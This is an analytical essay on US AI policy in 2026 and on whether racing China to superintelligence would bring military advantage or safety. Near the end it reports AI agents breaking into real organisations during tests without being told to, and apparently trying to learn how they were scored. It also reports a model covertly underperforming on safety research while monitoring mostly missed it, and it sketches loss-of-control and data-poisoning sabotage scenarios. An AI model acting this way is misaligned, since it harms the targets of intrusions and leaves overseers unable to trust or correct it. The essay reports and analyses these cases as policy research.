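On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the change covers letters, press statements, websites and policy documents but not existing rules, contracts or grants. Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

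The order could easily mislead people who follow the debate about superintelligence. SI has the legal definition that AI had before, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a program that recommends films. When officials say that America must lead the world in super intelligence, they may mean only that it should lead in AI, so the order is not evidence that Trump has adopted Aschenbrenner's goal. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until November 28 to draft a new definition for Congress.

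On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026), which summarizes a report by the news site India Narrative, describes the accord as a single page that asks each company to check its work in four ways: through internal controls, its own safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. Only the audits or evaluations involve anyone from outside the company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no requirement that the government can enforce.

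### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is a White House task force, not a branch of the armed forces like the Space Force. In his words, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), it coordinates the federal effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. The goal is again leadership, and the task force has no mandate to build anything.

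Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, names three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

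Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. It has until the middle of February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its members asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biosecurity, and on who controls AI models and is responsible for them. They did not discuss new laws or rules. This is consistent with Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), published before the first meeting, which described preventing overregulation as part of the task force's job.

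Yet the task force's leaders have been quite stern with the companies. In the week of their first case, which involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, they warned AI companies that late notification, inadequate fixes and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Michael is building a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. Biden's order had also required companies to tell the government about their models' dangers, though it concentrated on tests before release. After almost two years, Trump's officials decided they needed some of this information too.

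### Talks with China

While the administration was promising dominance, it was also holding talks with China. IANS reported that American and Chinese officials resumed formal discussions on AI in May 2026, for the first time since 2024. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI-related incidents to each other.

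An incident channel could be valuable. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into an American company during a test without being told to. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital or power company instead, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. A quick explanation through such a channel could have stopped them from retaliating, if they believed it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons and went on competing for decades.

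The channel suggests that both governments see some dangers as shared, since a state that cared only about staying ahead would have little reason to help a rival through an accident. It doesn't mean that Washington has given up on primacy, because neither government has to slow down or share technology to use it. The dialogue could go further, depending on what the two governments put on the agenda.

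### Companies as their own judges

Vance defended the accord by saying that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The India Narrative report disagrees, arguing that American primacy will rest on assurances from the companies that build advanced AI systems until the government can assess those systems for itself. It cites experiments in which AI agents deceived people or did harm when they faced conflicting goals or the prospect of replacement. These were simulations, as the report acknowledges, and they do not establish how often such behavior happens in ordinary use.

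The criticism is mostly fair, though it gives the government too little credit. The NSA's classified test is an independent assessment, and the Commerce Department has its own center for testing models. But the NSA is testing how well a model can hack. The test could measure that accurately and still miss a model that hides its mistakes or ignores instructions. The government also sees new models early only if the companies agree.

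Clayton may go further in the companies' direction. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), he might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization to write safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020. American stockbrokers have to follow the rules of FINRA, a private body that can fine them or expel them from the business. But FINRA works because the law requires most brokers to join and the SEC has to approve its rules. An AI version without those requirements would be closer to the accord, because the companies could leave whenever the standards became inconvenient.

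The risk of nationalization gives the companies a reason to make self-regulation work. In June 2026 David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI, remarked that AI laboratories were inviting nationalization. A laboratory that describes its product as a potential weapon, then shows that it can't control it, supports much of Aschenbrenner's case. Trump's officials have kept the companies private on the understanding that the companies can manage what they build, and a bad enough accident could quickly change the officials' minds.

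## Would a lead in AI give a decisive military advantage?

Trump's officials can pursue leadership in AI without knowing whether it will decide wars. But the case for the United States building superintelligence first depends on a lead in AI giving a country a decisive military advantage.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify two conditions for a lead in AI to give a decisive military advantage. AI would have to increase military power very suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual increase with their own projects, or interfere once they saw where it was heading. It would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions for the sake of argument, to show that racing would be dangerous even then.

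### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the power of a technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War. In *Situational Awareness*, he writes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and that the American-led coalition had no great advantage in troops or tanks. Yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided bombs, stealth aircraft and night sights.

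Military historians disagree about how much of this was due to technology. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, describes one camp that credits the coalition's weapons and another that credits its better training and skill. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that neither explanation was enough by itself. He argued that the coalition's weapons were so effective because Iraqi mistakes created easy targets and coalition troops were skilled enough to exploit them.

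Technology alone does not explain the record of the 1991 Gulf War well. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and by Biddle's estimate at least 600 of them fought back, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. The US Marines fought mostly in tanks from the 1960s, yet lost fewer of them than the Army lost of its newest tanks. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, American units with modern tanks usually lost mock battles to a well-drilled opposing force that simulated the T-72, the Soviet-designed tank that Iraq's best units used.

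Biddle's most detailed evidence comes from a battle on February 26, 1991, at a map line called 73 Easting. Iraq's Republican Guard had piled loose sand around its vehicles. The sand made them easy to spot on the flat desert and could not stop a tank round. The Guard's forward observers gave no warning, so many crews were probably not in their vehicles when the attack began.

Analysts later simulated the battle on a computer and varied the conditions. Under the real conditions, the Americans lost two vehicles and the Iraqis lost 86. When the simulated Iraqis dug in properly and received a warning, American losses rose to almost 50 vehicles, more than 70 percent of the force, and Iraqi losses fell to about 30, even though the Americans still had all their technology. In another run, the Iraqis repeated their mistakes, but the Americans advanced in a straggling formation and lost more than 25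 vehicles.

So even a lead as large as the coalition's might not produce a result like 1991 against a competent Chinese army. But when the simulated Iraqis corrected only one of their two mistakes, the Americans still destroyed them and lost at most about five vehicles. Biddle concluded that the better the attacker's technology, the fewer mistakes a defender can get away with. Against weapons from several decades in the future, a defender might have to avoid every mistake, which no army does.

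Nobody knows how skilled the Chinese army is, since it last fought a major war in 1979. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), the main lesson the army drew from the 1991 Gulf War was that its services needed to fight jointly with advanced technology, and it missed how much skill had mattered. AI might supply some of that skill. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 articles from Chinese military journals and newspapers, suggests that the army might use advanced AI to make up for weaknesses it sees in its own commanders.

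Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could destroy its army without risking an American city. Even so, Saddam Hussein stayed in power until a second war in 2003. The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can bring military superiority over a weaker opponent, but it doesn't show whether a lead could disarm a nuclear power.

### What a lead is worth

Whether a short lead in superintelligence could match the coalition's lead in the 1991 Gulf War depends on how much AI speeds up military research. If research runs ten times faster, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which matches the coalition's lead. At that speed, a six-month lead equals only five years. For six months to equal 20 years, research would have to run 40 times faster.

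Experts disagree widely about how much AI will speed up science. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) quote Microsoft's chief executive as wanting to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI might slow science down, because researchers could keep using a flawed theory if AI helped them get good predictions from it. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger but see no sound way to project how large the acceleration will be.

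A fortyfold speed-up is much harder to reach than a tenfold one. Suppose AI does all the thinking in a weapons program instantly, but physical tests take as long as they do now. If tests take up a tenth of the program's current time, the program can run at most ten times faster. To run 40 times faster, tests could take up no more than 2.5 percent of its current time. Simulations can replace some tests and robots could carry out others more quickly, but a lead of a few months would be decisive across all kinds of weapons only if nearly every slow step disappeared.

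Armed forces also have to test, build and field the weapons. A leader that wants to win before its rival has equally good AI has to subtract that time from its lead. If this takes two years, a three-year lead leaves one year for research, which at ten times the usual speed gives ten years of progress. A two-year lead would leave no time for research. Two years would also be unusually fast, since major Pentagon programs often take about a decade.

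The leader can wait longer if its rival would need just as much time to build its own weapons. The delay then postpones the leader's advantage without shrinking it, though it gives the rival more time to steal designs or prepare defenses.

Pruet and colleagues show how poorly such speeds fit current military planning. They imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040, sensing would reach the level planners would otherwise have expected around 2130. The US Navy plans to keep its new Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles, in service into the 2080s. Before the last of the 12 first goes on patrol, sensing would already be about 50 years ahead of what planners had expected by the end of the submarines' lives. Such a breakthrough could backfire on the United States if it spread, because the country keeps a much larger share of its warheads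 on submarines than China does.

Some authors expect a small lead to grow once AI does most AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes, without endorsing, a "dominance doctrine" that includes this belief. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that the leader could use its better AI to interfere with its rival's projects, then build an economic and industrial advantage before a military one. If so, a six-month lead could grow to several years, long enough to build weapons as well as design them. But the leader would have to stop its rival from copying or stealing its AI improvements, which American companies have not shown they can do.

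### Wonder weapons

Software takes much less time to field than submarines or missiles. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of mere months could be decisive, and his first example was superhuman hacking that shuts down an enemy's armed forces.

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND's Jim Mitre (2025) put the danger of "wonder weapons" first on the list he gave a Senate subcommittee. He asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. The country that had it might carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so complete that the victim could not retaliate through cyberspace.

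Mitre was describing something AGI might make possible, and even his example would not give a country a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power. China, for example, might still respond to an attack with nuclear missiles if its hackers could not respond.

An advantage could also appear suddenly in planning. Pruet and colleagues give the example of traps that only a planner who looks far enough ahead can see. Suppose an army moves its supplies in a way that works well for five decisions and fails at the sixth. A system that reliably looks five decisions ahead will recommend the move, while one that looks six ahead will avoid it or try to lure an enemy into making it. A slight improvement in AI might therefore make a large difference on the battlefield. However, real wars are much less predictable, and an enemy that falls into a trap may still have time to recover.

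### Disarming a nuclear power

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, the policy experts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy said that if AI undermined nuclear deterrence, it could make a state "unrivalled in its capabilities to threaten, coerce and dominate its adversaries." Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to undermine deterrence. He imagined sensors that could find the quietest submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every missile still launched.

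Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s, AI might cut the cost of military hardware so much that a country with a large lead could disarm a rival. The leading country would have to destroy the rival's silos, submarines and mobile launchers before they could fire, and shoot down any missiles that survived. Its leaders would also have to be willing to start a nuclear war.

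The attack would need to be almost perfect. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025. If an American attack destroyed 99 percent of them, six would survive. If American defenses had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, they would have a 53 percent chance of stopping all six. A president who ordered the attack would be accepting nearly even odds of losing at least one city, and nobody could rehearse the full plan beforehand.

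Submarines are the hardest targets to find. LawAI, a legal research institute, published a reply to Aschenbrenner that describes them as small metal tubes scattered hundreds of feet down across a vast ocean. Pimpale suggests searching from space with radar, which can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, and with lasers, which might detect a submarine as deep as 200 meters in clear weather.

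These methods would provide only brief sightings of submarines. An hour after a satellite spots a submarine moving at 5 knots, the submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 270 square kilometers. After 12 hours, the area would be about 39,000 square kilometers, nearly the size of Switzerland. Pimpale therefore thinks the attacker would also need underwater drones to follow each submarine continuously, which today's drones are not autonomous enough to do.

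Pruet and colleagues describe another possibility, that AI could make it easier to spread superconducting sensors across an ocean. These sensors are exceptionally good at detecting the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, but they have to be kept very cold. AI is starting to help scientists look for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough by February 2026.

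**Mobile launchers** are easier to see than submarines, but they can move and hide. Pimpale thinks the same radar satellites could track Chinese and Russian launchers in any weather. The Gulf War gives some reason for doubt. The coalition controlled the sky over Iraq and hunted its mobile Scud launchers for weeks, yet the survey the US Air Force commissioned afterward could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Sensors are far better now than in 1991, but American aircraft could not expect to fly so freely over China.

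AI can also help the side that is hiding. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND paper, recommends that American forces use AI for deception. China could do the same with decoy launchers and false radio signals, and an attacker would then have to hit every convincing decoy as well as the real launchers in the same few minutes.

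Missile silos stay in one place, and modern missiles are accurate enough to destroy them. Pimpale notes that greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads, which he thinks could reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack. But a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a country with good early warning can launch its own missiles in that time. To shorten the warning, Pimpale suggests firing missiles from submarines on low, flat paths, which could cover 2,000 kilometers in about ten minutes. China's largest silo fields are so far inland that American submarines would have to come close to the Chinese coast to hit them this way.

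**Command systems** are another target, since missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch. Pimpale doubts that hackers could shut down a warning system, but thinks AI could help them confuse or delay it. LawAI replies that nuclear weapons are simple by modern standards. The first ones contained no computers, and engineers of the 1950s would have understood the technology needed to deliver them. A government that feared hacking could go back to simpler equipment, or leave orders for submarine commanders to follow if they lose contact, as British prime ministers do.

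Missile defense depends mostly on cost. In Pimpale's example, an attacker can add a missile for $1 million, but the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, defending would become cheaper than attacking. The United States already plans to put interceptors in space as part of its Golden Dome program, but because they would orbit the Earth, only a small share would be close enough to stop a particular launch.

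Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, but his figures support a smaller saving. He cites the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two satellite-launch companies, where production makes up 31 to 51 percent of spending and research and administration make up the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, their products would still cost between a third and half as much as before. For the total to fall to a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent.

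Pimpale's partial answer is that much of the price of parts also pays for engineering. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. Large savings on some parts are therefore plausible, but he expects a tenfold reduction in the overall cost without any progress in robotics, and someone still has to assemble and launch tens of thousands of interceptors.

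RAND has not settled on one answer. Its collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), commissioned with a University of Pennsylvania institute, considers whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons within more people's reach. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller would rather the United States prepare to withstand and counter other countries' AI-enabled weapons than rely on getting AGI first.

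RAND researchers argued in a 2018 report, quoted by Government Executive (2018), that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles might "substantially undermine a state's sense of security." AI could therefore make a nuclear power feel threatened long before it could disarm that country.

None of Pimpale's requirements is clearly impossible to meet. But the attacker would have to meet all of them at once and be confident before striking that it had met them, while the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive the attack. A disarming strike is therefore the least likely use of a lead measured in months.

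### Inventing AI and adopting it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks countries gain power mainly by spreading a technology through their economies, so inventing it first matters less than people assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the United States overtook Britain in the late 19th century because it trained many mechanical engineers and used new machine tools in a wide range of industries. Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power.

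Ding and Allan Dafoe made a similar argument about war in "Engines of Power" (2023), which uses electricity as its main case. They concluded that technologies with many uses affect armed forces broadly but after a long delay, and that countries with a strong industrial base in the technology benefit most. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also noted in 2021 that industrialization unfolded in waves over decades. Katzke and Futerman cite Ding and Dafoe to support their first condition. If AI spreads as gradually as electricity did, other countries can keep up well enough to avoid military defeat.

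Despite his worry about wonder weapons, Mitre similarly told the senators that in the history of military innovation, being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to a breakthrough. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, made the same point to Pruet and colleagues, comparing an army that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

The Chinese military seems to have trouble adopting AI, as the Pentagon does. Wang and colleagues found that Chinese military writers want to use AI throughout the "kill chain", the series of steps from spotting a target to attacking it. They also complain that the army has too little data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who do not understand AI well enough. China could not solve these problems just by stealing an American model, and the Pentagon would still have difficulty adopting AI even if it had a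 better model.

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, with Rishi Bommasani, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Finding a flaw in software is a task of the first kind, while running a war is much closer to the second.

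The historical argument has a weakness, though. People had to learn how to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas AI that does the work of engineers could help to redesign the factory, write the manuals and train the staff. Nuclear weapons also did not have to spread through the economy before the United States could use them. It tested the first one in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima with another three weeks later.

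Adoption therefore matters most if AI changes war through better logistics, intelligence and production, and less if a small team could design one weapon and use it immediately. Researchers at RAND allow for both possibilities by dividing the competition into five races. These include separate races to develop AGI, gain military power from AI and adopt it across the economy, so a country could develop AGI first but lose the others.

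### The American lead in late 2026

In early December 2026, the best American models were some months ahead of the best open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), which were Chinese. Sebastian Raschka reported in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The American lead may be larger than public models suggest, because leading American laboratories have stronger models they have not released.

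Chinese models are improving quickly at hacking, the skill most relevant to a wonder weapon. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on a hacking test, up from 33 percent for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (October 2026). The model's score was 90.5 percent before Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse. The Chinese government could presumably ask Moonshot for the stronger version.

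The United States has a much larger lead in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the largest American data center has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's site, one of China's largest.

This compares only two data centers. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how much AI output of a given quality a whole country can produce, and how quickly its government could redirect that capacity in an emergency. A country with fewer chips might do well on the second measure if its government already controls them. Pruet and colleagues also leave open whether ten times the computing power would lead to decisively faster discoveries.

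AI is already doing a good deal of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI's "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" reports uneven results across tasks. In October, the company's agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks they received for monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those for writing code that serves models to users.

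These shares allow a rough estimate of the speed-up. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would move at about 1.35 times its previous speed. A six-month lead would then be worth about eight months of ordinary progress, compared with the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's example. AI would have to take over 90 percent of the work for a tenfold speed-up and 97.5 percent for a fortyfold one. The true speed-up could be lower, because AI takes time to do its share, or higher, because it also runs experiments nobody would otherwise have tried. Military research may well be slower to benefit, since more of it involves physical testing.

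The share is rising so fast that the calculation will soon be out of date. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. If that forecast is right, a few months' lead in AI research could soon be worth years of progress, first in hacking and other software. A lead in tracking submarines or intercepting missiles would take longer to gain, because the United States would still have to build and launch the equipment.

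## Would racing make the United States safer?

If a few months' lead in AI research could soon be worth years of progress, the United States and China both have a strong reason to move faster. Whether Americans end up safer depends largely on how the two governments respond to each other.

Advocates of racing argue that restraint would be more dangerous. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner dismissed the idea of a treaty because he thought "breakout" would be too easy. A country that agreed to stop would still have its chips, data centers and researchers, so it could start again within weeks. Cheating would also bring a larger advantage than it did in the Cold War. When the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, a few dozen hidden ones made little difference. In an intelligence explosion, a country that fell months behind might never catch up, so a single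 hidden project could decide the outcome. Aschenbrenner also pointed to the disappointing record of treaties on climate change, which he considered a far easier problem.

He also thought a country needed a clear lead to have time for safety work. If he was right on all these points, even a government that would prefer to go slowly should race. Two replies accept that superintelligence might be decisive but conclude that racing to build it would make the United States less safe.

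### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would not let the United States win the race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt had chaired NSCAI, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a country building a superintelligence would endanger everyone if it lost control of it and could dictate to everyone if it kept control. They expect the country's rivals, in danger either way, to try to disable the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and expect to survive. They think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, without any treaty.

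A rival would probably begin with espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let a rival spy on most AI companies. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the developer might never notice the interference. If that failed, a rival could openly attack a data center's cooling system or power supply with malware, and then attack the building itself with missiles, though Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone would need them. The last step would be a wider conflict, with attacks on many data centers or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

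Protecting a project against all this would be very hard. No country can currently defend a data center above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could bribe the staff or sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which Congress's China commission had recommended four months earlier, to end in extreme escalation. They still want the United States to compete, for example by making its own advanced chips and drones, but they oppose an attempt at what they call a "strategic monopoly", which is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

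Critics doubt that the two sides could agree on what would justify an attack. An AI project becomes dangerous gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI research that runs without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. But companies are approaching this point gradually. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, for example, and no particular share is an obvious red line.

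Hendrycks and colleagues respond that governments should explain in advance how they would escalate. They could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help them tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs consumer products. That might work, but Washington and Beijing would first have to say what they consider dangerous.

Rivals may also be unable to see enough of each other's AI work. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that companies' security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments watch and interfere. Training a leading model currently takes many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, but that could change. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could eventually examine the code at a data center and report only whether it broke the rules. They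 call this speculative, and each government would have to trust the inspector.

Barnett and Scher also worry about escalation. They rate the risk of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage and under an American national project, although they think sabotage would make losing control of AI less likely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, and they favor an international halt. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centers far from cities and preparing cyberattacks that would make missiles unnecessary, in the hope of limiting escalation.

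Historical cases only partly support their theory. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but it decided not to. The countries that did suffer such attacks, including Iraq in 1981 and Iran when the Stuxnet malware damaged its centrifuges, had no nuclear weapons. China would take a much greater risk by bombing a data center in Texas. Covert sabotage seems more plausible, but it cannot deter a company that doesn't notice it, and it might only delay the project, as Stuxnet did.

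Sabotage therefore seems more likely to slow a race than to prevent one. It still weakens the case for racing, because an American project that provoked sabotage would gain a smaller lead and create a greater risk of war than its supporters expected.

### Three dangers of a race

Katzke and Futerman accept the racing advocates' assumption that superintelligence would be decisive. They also assume that governments know this and care most about survival. They argue that a race would be extremely dangerous under these assumptions.

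They discuss the danger of war first, and their reasoning resembles that of Hendrycks and colleagues. They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might keep the project secret, but its construction and electricity use would reveal it. Or China might expect to win and so have no reason to attack.

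The third possibility creates a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. China would feel confident only if the race were close, and a close race would leave the United States no time to pause for safety work. A wide lead would provide that time but give China more reason to attack. Similarly, if Chinese spies can steal the results, the United States is funding China's progress, and if they can't, China has a stronger reason to use force.

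Katzke and Futerman argue that the threat of American nuclear retaliation might not deter a Chinese attack, because Chinese leaders might expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war, and prefer that risk to permanent inferiority. They cite a war game about a race to build very advanced AI, in which the players who were behind regularly went to war. Those players were not risking their own cities, so the game is weak evidence of what a government would do.

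The second danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that behaves in ways they did not intend. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that it is more likely, and worse, if superintelligence would be decisive. A system that could defeat every other country's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. And a lead would be decisive only if AI improved extremely quickly, which would leave little time to check whether the methods that controlled one system still worked on the next.

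Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the first atomic test. Some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Officials in an AI race might accept a 10 percent risk of losing control, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit, because they consider defeat just as bad.

The third danger is that, if the United States won the race, the few people in charge of the system could overpower everyone else in the country and destroy the democracy that winning was meant to protect.

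### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think each country would prefer mutual restraint to winning a race. That makes the situation a trust dilemma, in which a country races only because it distrusts the other, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country is better off racing whatever the other does.

In their model, each country gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. These numbers are illustrative, and they make restraint look easy. Let p be the probability that China will show restraint. The expected payoff to the United States is 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Restraint is better whenever p is above one-ninth, so the United States should hold back even if it thinks China will probably race.

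Less extreme numbers make trust more important. Suppose the payoffs to the United States are these:

| | China shows restraint | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States shows restraint** | 4 | 0 |
| **The United States races** | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that China will hold back, restraint is now worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The two are equal when p is two-thirds. If American officials put p at 60 percent, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they should race. At 80 percent, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so they should hold back.

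If the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from not racing at any probability. The United States should then race even if it is certain that China won't. If China's payoffs are the same, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each if neither had raced.

The argument depends on whether racing alone is better than joint restraint, and the chance of losing control strongly affects that. Suppose that joint restraint is worth 4 to the United States, and that winning alone is worth 6 if it keeps control of its AI and 0 if it doesn't. If the chance of losing control is one in six, racing alone is worth 5, which is better than restraint, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is one in two, racing alone is worth 3, which is worse than restraint, as in the trust dilemma.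 The two options are equal when the chance is one in three. A higher chance of losing control should also make it worse for both countries to race, so restraint would require less trust.

The number for joint restraint is also debatable. Someone who expects China to use a pause to catch up will put it below 4. Even if Americans believe they are in a trust dilemma, Chinese leaders will race if they think winning alone would be best.

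Katzke and Futerman give an example of how suspicion can lead a cautious government to race. In it, American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if they don't build it, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which they consider as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will choose the 10 percent risk. To change its mind, someone would have to persuade it that its own project is more dangerous than it thinks, or that China is less likely to build superintelligence.

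### The incidents of 2026

Nobody can measure the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, but companies had several accidents with weaker systems in 2026. METR found that the agents' main motive in the Hugging Face break-in seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring them. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but someone had connected them to the internet by mistake, and the models discounted evidence that their targets were real.

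Neither company lost control permanently, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they were doing. But the companies had arranged these tests themselves and still didn't foresee what their systems would do. People are also more likely to misconfigure a test when they are in a hurry.

A less dramatic finding may matter more for Aschenbrenner's plan to pause for safety research, since he expected AI to do much of that research. In "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse on some safety work without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, compared with about 16 percent when it was described as research to make AI more capable. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this. OpenAI thought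 the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of the tasks openly, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. Even so, a government that paused for six months and gave the work to such a model might get much less safety research than it expected.

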